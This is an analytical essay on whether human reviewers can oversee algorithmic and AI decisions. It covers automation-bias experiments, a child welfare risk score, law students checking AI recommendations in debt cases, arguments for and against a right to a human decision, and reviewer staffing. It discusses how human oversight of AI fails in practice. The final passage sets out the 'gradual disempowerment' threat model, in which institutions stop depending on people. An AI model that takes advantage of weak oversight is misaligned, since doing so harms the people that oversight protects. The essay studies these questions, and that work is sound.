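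Two groups are now seeking compensation on a much larger scale. Worker Info Exchange, led by former driver James Farrar, has brought a collective action in the Netherlands for around 240,000 drivers across Europe. Ben Ali and Dehaye are preparing another with about 19,000 drivers. Ben Ali estimates that claims could reach around €40,000 each, or €760 million in total, nearly as much as the fine.

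People can claim compensation under the GDPR only for damage that the breach caused, which some drivers will find easier to show than others. Suppose the software wrongly blocks a driver for fraud on a Friday and Uber restores her account on Monday. She can estimate her loss from what she earned on other weekends. A driver who permanently lost his account over low ratings has a harder case, because Uber can reply that an employee would have removed him for the same ratings. He would have to show what the employee might have noticed, for instance that many of the low ratings came from passengers he had stopped from drinking in his car. Uber probably holds the records that could prove this.

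## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Most of the rules described so far assume that a person reviewing a machine's output can tell when it is wrong. Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that human oversight does not protect people from inaccurate or unfair algorithms, and that policies requiring it let agencies adopt flawed tools and avoid responsibility for the harm. The evidence supports him only in part. Recruiters and bankers in recent experiments followed biased advice and rejected useful advice, but child welfare workers and law students caught many of the errors.

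### Recruiters with a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of 1,526 scenarios, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Names and club memberships on the CVs signalled the candidates' race. The researchers simulated the AI system so they could set how strongly it favoured one group. According to the University of Washington (2025), the men on the CVs were equally qualified.

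Participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the system favoured a group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Earlier experience of hiring made no difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%.

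The participants had little chance of spotting this bias in the files. Since the candidates were equally qualified, each recommendation was defensible by itself, and only the pattern across many recommendations was wrong. A recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time does not see that pattern, however carefully she reads, but a manager who compares selection rates over a year might notice it without reading any CVs.

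*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

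The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Deciding on their own, the professionals had favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but this experiment suggests that a warning about a system's faults may change very little.

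Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because the professionals often overrode the advice. Even when a model's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and despite their frequent overrides, the generic model's bias still influenced their choices.

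Some of these overrides may reflect selective adherence, which means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs and rejecting the rest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined it in public-sector decisions in 2023, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their study overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. The data support the weaker claim that personal preferences influenced choices as much with a model as without one, so the models neither strengthened the professionals' prejudices nor restrained them. This is still a reason not to rely on a reviewer to remove discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

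### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from official records. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

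The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some inputs, for instance by returning zeros for a family's history, so the screen had sometimes shown the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

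Hotline workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those flagged because of a calculation error. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had understated and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the understated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline workers seem to have picked out real problems.

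De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the information and experience the workers had besides the score. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which were still correct when the software's inputs were not. They had done the job for years without a score. It is unclear whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. The study could not test this because it looked at past decisions and could not vary the conditions. The workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families, though some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons.

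### Law students and unopposed debt claims

The best recent evidence on language models comes from a study of default judgments. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check the creditor's papers without hearing from the defendant. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each of them up to ten minutes per case to review twelve real debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. A randomly chosen group also saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

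Across the requirements, students with the assistant were correct an average of 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it, and they worked about a quarter faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant helped more with some requirements than others. When a creditor asked for more money than its original complaint allowed, aided students noticed in 17 of 18 reviews and unaided students in 11. When the papers didn't prove who owned the debt, both groups noticed in only half of the six reviews.

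The assistant's design probably explains much of the result. Each recommendation came with quotations or tables that the software had found in the case file, so a student could check a payment date by reading one highlighted line instead of searching some 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence they can verify makes them rely less. The recruiters and bankers in the Commission's experiment also got explanations, but these were plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic had counted, with no evidence they could check.

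A much larger experiment with working judges provides less evidence about mistakes. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive a legal chatbot with training tailored to it, the chatbot with general training, or general training without the chatbot. A district with a median share of judges in the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. But the appeal rate is a weak measure of accuracy, since litigants may not notice an error or be able to afford an appeal. The Decoder reports that about a fifth of the judges' requests asked the chatbot to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning by itself. The study's main results do not show how often the judges caught its mistakes.

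### Corrections and new mistakes

A reviewer who catches errors can still make the results worse, because she may also overturn decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after her review is

e(1 − c) + w(1 − e)

and it is lower than *e* only if c·e is greater than w·(1 − e).

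Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but also overturns 2% of its correct results. She fixes 150 of the 500 errors and introduces 190 new ones among the 9,500 correct results, so the total number of errors rises from 500 to 540. She still looks conscientious, and each of her 150 corrections helps someone the machine had treated wrongly.

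At an error rate of 5%, the machine produces 19 correct results for every wrong one, so *c* must be more than 19 times *w* for the review to help. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, *c* must be more than 99 times *w*. A reviewer who keeps the same habits then corrects 30 of 100 errors but adds 198, raising the total to 268. With a system that is wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewer reduces the errors from 2,000 to 1,560.

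The formula counts all errors equally, but the law often does not. If the 150 corrections restored medical treatment to patients who needed it, and the 190 new errors made an insurer pay for unnecessary treatment, a legislature could reasonably prefer 540 errors to 500. California's SB 1120 makes roughly this choice by requiring a clinician only when the outcome would be bad for the patient.

The arithmetic fits the findings of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

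The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it (*g* = 0.53), but they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The experiments cover very different tasks, so the averages cannot predict how a particular benefits office will perform, but they make it risky to assume that adding a person to an accurate system improves the decisions.

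The law students corrected about as many of the assistant's wrong recommendations as they rejected correct ones. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone, by at most three percentage points, so their corrections outnumbered their mistaken rejections. On the seventh, they were less accurate (91% against 93%). Worledge and colleagues did not find the students' advantage statistically significant.

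### What an override rate can prove

The invented example also shows that an override rate proves little by itself. All four reviewers below see the same 10,000 cases, 500 of which the machine got wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 |
| Corrects 30% of errors, overturns 2% of correct results | 150 | 190 | 3.4% | 540 |
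| Overturns 3% of cases at random | 15 | 285 | 3% | 770 |
| Overturns only real errors | 300 | 0 | 3% | 200 |

The last two reviewers have identical override rates, but one leaves almost four times as many errors as the other. The best possible reviewer would override only 5% of the cases, or 0.1% if the machine were wrong once in a thousand cases. A low override rate is suspicious only when there is independent evidence that the machine makes many more errors than the reviewer corrects.

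The Los Angeles court's record contains evidence of this kind, although its staff were reviewing creditors' requests, not a machine's output. Worledge and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment. The court had granted all of them, but six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as an expired time limit. Granting every request would have been correct if all 92 had been sound, so the auditors could identify the mistakes only because three trained law students had separately reread each file.

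The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a case and must verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. If they read every page, they would have just over four seconds for each. The auditors' research assistants needed 14 minutes per case. Time records like these are better evidence of token review than override rates are, because they can show that a proper review was impossible, however accurate the machine was.

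A high override rate is also hard to interpret. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge rejected an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail in 30% of cases, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The judge was evidently not approving every recommendation automatically, but the figure does not show whether the rejections were right. That is hard to find out because nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have returned to court. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

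Tests with planted errors, which the Dutch regulator and Spain's AI supervisor recommend, measure *c* directly but do not measure *w*. A clerk who knows a test is coming could catch every planted error by rejecting anything slightly odd. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers help should also include files where the machine is known to be right, and count how many the reviewers overturn.

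### When reviewers helped

The hotline workers and the law students had evidence independent of the machine's conclusion. Having such evidence seems to be the most important condition for catching mistakes, and it explains why the same person might catch a miscalculated score but miss a racial preference.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology, found that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI's advice in their final judgements. Those who reported more professional experience relied on it less, although the paper warns that experienced people may also ignore accurate advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the general public. It also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so teaching reviewers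 to be sceptical could raise both *c* and *w*.

Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before they see the machine's. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a system that considered a person's own first prediction and gave advice only when it seemed likely to help. People who got this selective advice predicted more accurately, and responded more to the advice, than people who got advice every time. Those who got constant advice often failed to recognise when they needed it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

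A bank could apply this to its loan officers fairly cheaply. An officer would read the payslips and record a provisional decision before the software showed her its score. If her decision and the score agreed, she could finish the file quickly and spend the time she saved on files where they disagreed. The bank would lose some of the speed it bought the software for, but its log would record what she thought before the machine could influence her.

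Feedback is harder to provide. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. A bank finds out which borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its reviewers therefore learn about wrongful approvals but almost never about wrongful refusals, the errors that people take to a data protection authority. The bank could learn more about wrongful refusals by lending small sums to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and telling its reviewers which of them repaid.

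## Is a human decision worth having if the machine is more accurate?

Where software is more accurate than people, a right to a human decision is worth having only if it gives the people affected something besides accuracy. Whether it does may depend on how much is at stake. In one invented case, a camera reads a number plate and software fines the driver €60 for parking where a sign forbids it. In another, a court must decide whether to take a two-year-old from her mother, who has relapsed into drug use, and place the child with foster parents. We assume that software would make fewer mistakes than people in both cases.

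### Huq's case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) examined the usual reasons for the right and found that none of them justifies it, often because human deciders have the same faults as machines. He considered decisions the state makes in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare decisions.

Huq first points out that people are involved in every machine decision, since they choose the software's goal and training data. The right therefore makes sense only as a demand that a person be involved after the machine has classified someone. He then asks what a person would add at that point.

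He thinks a human decision is unlikely to be more accurate, because machines often make fewer errors overall on tasks that both can do. He cites an estimate by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes that reoffending among people released in domestic violence cases could fall from 20% to 10% if software replaced judges. He also notes that differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005. This shows that judges are inconsistent, but not which of their sentences were right.

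Dignity does not clearly favour human decisions either. When a welfare claimant goes before an official, a powerful stranger examines her failings, perhaps in a hurry or with dislike. Huq thinks an impersonal program might humiliate her less.

The demand for reasons is no stronger an argument for human decisions, because officials often give none. Police stop people in the street without explanation, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear most appeals without one. Huq adds that the reasons for a machine's decision already exist in its designers' choices. This is his least convincing answer, because the designers can explain why the software counts unpaid rent against an applicant but not why it treats a particular applicant as owing rent.

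He tentatively concludes that people might be better off with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software would not rely on flawed training data and would meet the industry's common standards. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require of it. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese restates the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

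Huq himself raises the hardest case for his position, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who did not get federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that appeals would also attract people whom the machine had rightly refused, that wealth and education may predict who appeals, and that the agency would do more good by spending the money for appeals on fixing the system. He also argues that an error is not in itself a wrong, because criminal courts accept that they will sometimes convict innocent people.

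But accepting in advance that some errors will happen is different from leaving a known error in place. Nobody would cite a court's low error rate as a reason to keep a man in prison after DNA had cleared him, although Huq notes that the Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct verdict. Taylor's case shows that somebody had to be able to correct the record, but it does not prove that a person should have decided her application.

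Huq also considers machines unsuitable, now and for the foreseeable future, for decisions with an ethical element, which limits his argument in the second case. Software might accurately estimate a 30% risk that the two-year-old will come to serious harm at home. Whether 30% is enough to separate her from her mother is a moral question, so on Huq's own terms the court should decide it. However, Huq treats bail as a suitable task for machines, even though it raises the same kind of question, since somebody must decide how much risk justifies locking a person up. A legislature could fix the threshold beforehand, but then every family with the same score would get the same answer.

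### Judging the judge by the opinion

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, goes further and would let software decide even most of the moral and constitutional questions that reach a supreme court. He argues that people should assess a judge by the quality of its judgments, whether the judge is a person or software.

Volokh would test a program by having it and, say, ten average human judges each write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts, who don't know which opinions came from the program, would then say which ones persuade them. Volokh considers the program good enough if it does at least as well as the average human. It does not have to beat the best judge, because courts cannot fill every post with the best judge. He answers the objection that software has no compassion by saying that the parties need compassionate *judgments*, which the panel can be asked to look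 for. He would allow an all-human council to review the few cases that depend on a society's most contested values.

Kieffaber (2026) makes a newer version of the argument in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. He imagines a new country in 2030 where people write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also ask it in advance whether something is legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should simply apply the words of a statute, have no principled reason to object.

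He and Volokh are largely right about the parking fine. If the fine is correct, the driver has little reason to care whether a person or a machine issued it, and she would benefit from being able to ask beforehand whether she may park there.

The child's case shows two weaknesses in Volokh's test. First, a persuasive opinion can rest on a false account of the facts. If the software overlooks a doctor's letter saying that the mother has completed treatment, its opinion may be more persuasive as a result. Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test, but family disputes are often mostly about the facts. Second, he would have the program pick the result it can defend most persuasively and then write that defence, which need not describe how it reached the result. He replies that human judges often cannot say why they believed a witness either. Still, a mother who refutes every reason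 in such an opinion may not have addressed what produced the decision. The Court of Justice required more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a credit agency had to explain the principles it actually applied.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even if software perfectly predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of reasons that make a judicial decision valid. Someone who only wants the right answer can ignore this objection, but it matters if a judgment is also something a court does to a person and needs a reason to do.

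### Deciders who could stand in the same place

One reply to Huq and Volokh would apply even if machines made no mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should also be subject to decisions of that kind, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a defendant, for example, knows that she could one day be on trial herself. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be defendants.

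This reply by definition requires a human decider. A parking fine doesn't need one, because the councillors who approved the cameras also drive and are subject to the same fines, so citizens' equality can be secured when the rule is made. In the child's case no rule settles the outcome, and it seems reasonable to want a decider who knows what it would mean to lose a child. But a judge with a good income and a private doctor may face little real risk of a visit from child welfare officers, so a jury comes closer than she does to the ideal of a decider who could face the same decision.

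Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, answers that role-reversal is only a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. Requiring a human judge could also lead to more errors. Suppose that in 1,000 child-removal cases judges make 50 plain errors of fact, such as mistaking a bone disease for abuse, and software makes 20. Anyone who insists on a human judge for the sake of equality has to justify the extra 30 errors to those families.

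In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect the idea to mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is a favour, so nobody can have a right to it. That is true of the favour itself, but a person can still have a right to put her case to somebody who can grant it. If the driver parked illegally because her son had stopped breathing, an official can cancel the fine a week later. Mercy here requires a human with the power to cancel fines, but software can still issue them. Mercy helps less in the second case, because leniency towards the mother may put the child at risk.

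### Individual treatment, contest and answerability

The other replies concern what the state owes the individual, and they do not all require a human decider.

Many people feel that a decision based on statistics about others is unjust, however accurate it is. Huq explains part of this with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees a blue screen has evidence about the screen now, but someone who relies on the nine-tenths figure would believe it was blue whatever it showed. Likewise, a council that knows only that 95% of the cars on a street have overstayed should not fine them all. Such fines would also fail to deter overstaying, since a driver who left on time would be fined anyway. A camera that photographs each car would solve both problems, so this part of individual justice requires individual evidence but not a human.

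Fairness in the individual case, as German lawyers call it, demands more because the decider must notice facts nobody anticipated. For example, the child's grandmother may have moved in next door last week. A scoring tool with fixed inputs has no field for this, but a language model can read about it in a letter. The objection to machine decisions has therefore weakened since Huq wrote, and now concerns how much weight to give the grandmother's presence. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed humans with machines fail to take into account. On this view, a human should decide the child's case, while the driver's case needs at most a human who can make exceptions.

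The right to contest a decision suggests a role for a person after the decision is made. If the driver sends a photograph of a branch covering the sign, software could check it and cancel the fine. If she says the software misreads photographs, she needs someone or something independent of it to review the case, because the same program would probably repeat the error. Huq argues that such appeals are often pointless where the law already fixes which facts count, but that does not address Taylor's complaint that the system had one of those facts wrong.

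A later appeal is often not enough for the mother. If a court hears her case six months after the removal, the child may have settled with foster parents, and the delay itself becomes a reason not to return the child. The mother must be able to contest the evidence before the order takes effect, in front of someone who has not already decided the case. This does not necessarily require a human to decide every removal.

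Answerability requires someone to take responsibility for a decision and justify it to the person affected. The head of the parking department can do this for a parking fine. She chose the cameras, she can publish their error rate, and the council can dismiss her if she ignores it. The director of a child welfare agency could answer for a removal system in the same way, but he could not tell a mother why he thought her child had to be removed, because he never considered her case. If she is owed that explanation, it has to come from the person who made the decision.

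Requiring a person to sign a decision does not ensure that she can answer for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in disputes over unemployment benefits and cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool recommends an outcome, and a human referee signs the decision or revises it. If she revises it, the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. The referee is formally answerable for the decision, but if a claimant asked for her reasons, she might give the tool's reasons instead of her own.

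### Whether people see human decisions as fairer

Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that some research suggests people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. In a 2018 study quoted by Huq, Binns and colleagues found that the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data seemed unfair to some people. In an Accenture survey the same year, most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, though a virtual appointment may also be with a human doctor.

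People sometimes act on such preferences even when it leaves them worse off. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. People made the choices instead and found far fewer bad pipes.

Some evidence from outside government suggests that people don't always prefer a human decision. Coglianese reports that eBay customers who use its fully automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about government, because eBay customers chose the platform and can leave it. Huq and Coglianese both expect the preference for humans to fade as people get used to machines, but neither offers survey data showing that it has.

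Governments' support for the right is poor evidence of what the public wants. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed such a right, but notes that the proposals have attracted little public attention. Researchers could settle the matter by telling survey respondents that the machine makes fewer mistakes, then asking whether they would still want a person to decide about a parking fine or a child.

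Even a large fairness gap would not show that human decisions are actually fairer, but it would still matter because people who distrust a court may be less willing to obey it. Huq cites research that links being heard by an official to greater compliance with the law afterwards, though he notes that other researchers have challenged it.

### A limit on what institutions can do

Requiring a human decision may also benefit the public in a way that neither the driver nor the mother would notice in their own cases. Huq observes that machines make a power easier to use, so requiring a person for each decision slows its use. His example is armed drones, where a human role might prevent a rapid increase in killing.

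Suppose a city employs 20 wardens who can each issue 50 fines a day. The city can issue at most 1,000 fines a day, so it has to concentrate on the cars that block traffic. Cameras could fine every driver who stays two minutes too long. Each fine would be correct, but the city would become much stricter without anyone changing the law. Requiring a human decision is a clumsy remedy, since the council could cap the number of fines or allow ten minutes' grace.

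The limit is more valuable when an agency wants to remove children from their families. If software could order removals without a judge, the agency could examine every family in the city. When a judge must approve each order, the agency has to choose its cases, and the judge can refuse. A judge who thinks the whole policy is cruel can say so in a published ruling, and enough refusals may force the agency to change the policy.

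Huq doubts that an individual right can restrain powerful institutions, because scattered individuals rarely use it together. He would prefer audits or directly breaking up concentrations of power. His objection is strong against human review that a person must request, but weaker against decisions that the law reserves for a judge or an official, because those don't depend on a complaint.

The two kinds of value also lead to different rules on consent. If the human decision exists for the driver's benefit, she should be free to give it up for a quicker answer, as Article 22 of the GDPR allows. If it exists to restrain the agency, the mother's consent should not be enough to remove the judge, who is also there to protect other families in the city. But a judge who signs forty removal orders an hour does little to protect them, because she delays the agency by only ninety seconds a case.

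## Can the human keep control when AI prepares the decision?

A judge who signs forty orders an hour has too little time to consider each one, but an official with plenty of time can also have little influence if software has selected everything she reads. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) observes that regulators usually think of the "human in the loop" as someone involved in one algorithmic decision. The paper considers this view misleading because people affect such systems at many other points.

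### One claim, from form to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker in an EU country has a damaged spine and claims a disability benefit. The online form asks whether he can lift a five-kilo bag and accepts only "yes" or "no". He can lift it in the morning but not by the afternoon, so he ticks "yes". Triage software finds his answers consistent and fast-tracks the claim without a medical examination. A language model condenses 60 pages of medical records into half a page, leaving out a physiotherapist's note that he cannot sit for more than 20 minutes. It then drafts a refusal on the ground that he could do desk work.

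An official spends fifteen minutes reading the form, the summary and the draft. All three are consistent, so she signs the refusal. She knows the rules and could have awarded the benefit, but a colleague in her place would probably have signed too. The outcome depended on a badly designed question, the choice of route and a missing sentence, none of which she controlled.

| Step | Who set the options | Main rules in the EU |
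|---|---|---|
| Intake form | Staff who wrote the questions | GDPR duty to keep data accurate; national procedural law |
| Triage | Whoever chose the risk factors and the cut-off | Article 22 of the GDPR if the selection itself has serious effects; AI Act |
| Evidence summary | The supplier and whoever wrote the model's instructions | AI Act, unless the provider can claim the exemption for preparatory tasks |
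| Draft decision | The supplier and the agency's managers | AI Act, including the power to override; the SCHUFA reasoning if officials draw strongly on drafts |
| Signature | Managers, through staffing and targets | GDPR test of meaningful involvement; national rules reserving discretion for officials |
| Appeal | The agency's review unit, then a court | National administrative law; explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act |

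The worker's best argument is that the official lacked information, one of the four requirements of meaningful involvement, because she saw only what the software had selected. To make this argument, he first has to discover that the note was missing, and he will not learn that from a refusal letter based on the summary. If the review unit works from the same summary, it will probably repeat the mistake. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that building trust is one of the aims of oversight under the AI Act. The worker may trust a refusal more because a person signed it, and so be less likely to appeal.

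Public agencies already use software at these early steps. American states face financial penalties if their food stamp programmes make too many payment errors. According to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model to help choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will decide every selected case, but that some of the selection criteria will stay secret. A claimant can therefore dispute the official's decision but may never learn why the model selected her claim. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment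 error, so about four in five reviews burden a claimant without finding one. That figure does not measure the new model's accuracy.

### Fifteen minutes or thirty seconds

An agency's staffing largely determines how closely officials can examine each claim. An agency that decides a million claims a year and spends 15 minutes on each needs 250,000 hours of work, or about 156 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. At 30 seconds a claim, it needs about 8,300 hours, or five reviewers, and can still truthfully report that a human signed every decision. If each reviewer costs €60,000 a year, the longer review costs about €9.4 million and the shorter one about €310,000.

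A parliament can therefore require human decisions and, in the same year, approve a budget for forty reviewers. However carefully the law describes their authority and competence, those reviewers would have just under four minutes per claim. Reviewers at the better-funded agency, with fifteen minutes per claim, would still depend on summaries, because they would have only 15 seconds for each page of the warehouse worker's medical records.

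Forty reviewers could do more good if the agency had them spend more time on proposed refusals than on proposed approvals. If the software proposes refusing a fifth of the claims, about 31 reviewers can spend 15 minutes on each proposed refusal, which leaves the other nine about a minute for each proposed approval. But a claim granted at too low a rate also counts as an approval, so a reviewer has only about a minute to notice the mistake.

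### Reviewers who lose their skill and keep the blame

Experience helped the child welfare workers in Allegheny County notice wrong scores, but their successors may never have worked without a score. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace labour with AI use up the human abilities they need to govern complex systems, partly because they cut the junior jobs in which people learn. Its evidence comes from software development, so applying its argument to benefits decisions is a plausible inference. An official who has only corrected AI drafts, for example, has never had to judge from the medical file alone whether someone can hold a job.

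Her signature still makes her the obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology at that person's expense.

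In Australia's home care system for older people, a person is involved from the start but cannot control the decision. An assessor records the older person's needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm then sets the level of funding. Since November 2025, assessors have been unable to override the result. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr described someone with motor neurone disease who asked for more support, but the tool assigned them less. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

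The department blamed assessors for inappropriate results (*DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, The Medical Republic). The minister, Sam Rae, had earlier told parliament that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He has a point, because an assessor who enters a wrong answer can cause a wrong result. But it is unfair to hold assessors responsible for results that they recognised as wrong and had no power to change.

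The government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The timing does not prove that it wanted to save money. HelloCare (2026) reports that the government has defended itself by pointing to the low rate of formal reviews, but that people in the sector dispute this defence. Frail people may accept a wrong result because they cannot face challenging it.

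### Decisions that no individual can appeal

The warehouse worker can appeal against the refusal, but he has no individual right to change the question about the five-kilo bag, the number of reviewers or the rule that defines who is disabled. People influence these choices together, through elections, unions and public consultations. Governments have begun to use AI there too.

When British officials reviewed the water industry in 2025, their AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 public submissions into themes in about two hours. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. That is about 1.6 seconds per submission, so they cannot have read them all. If the tool had grouped an unusual objection under a broader theme, ministers might never have seen it. Article 22 of the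 GDPR would not help the person who wrote the objection, because sorting her submission is not a decision about her.

AI can also help people hold a government to account. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in draft gambling legislation. The mistake let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker's article. Such tools help most when people can check the result against the original text, as they could here.

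Regulators and courts face the same pressure to automate as benefits agencies because they have more files than their staff can handle. A court might use a language model to summarise the worker's appeal. If the agency and the court use the same model, both summaries may leave out the physiotherapist's note, and the judge will take their agreement as confirmation.

### When institutions stop needing people

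In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they depend on human labour and thought. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it cannot neglect them entirely, and soldiers and clerks can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live largely on revenue such as oil money, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

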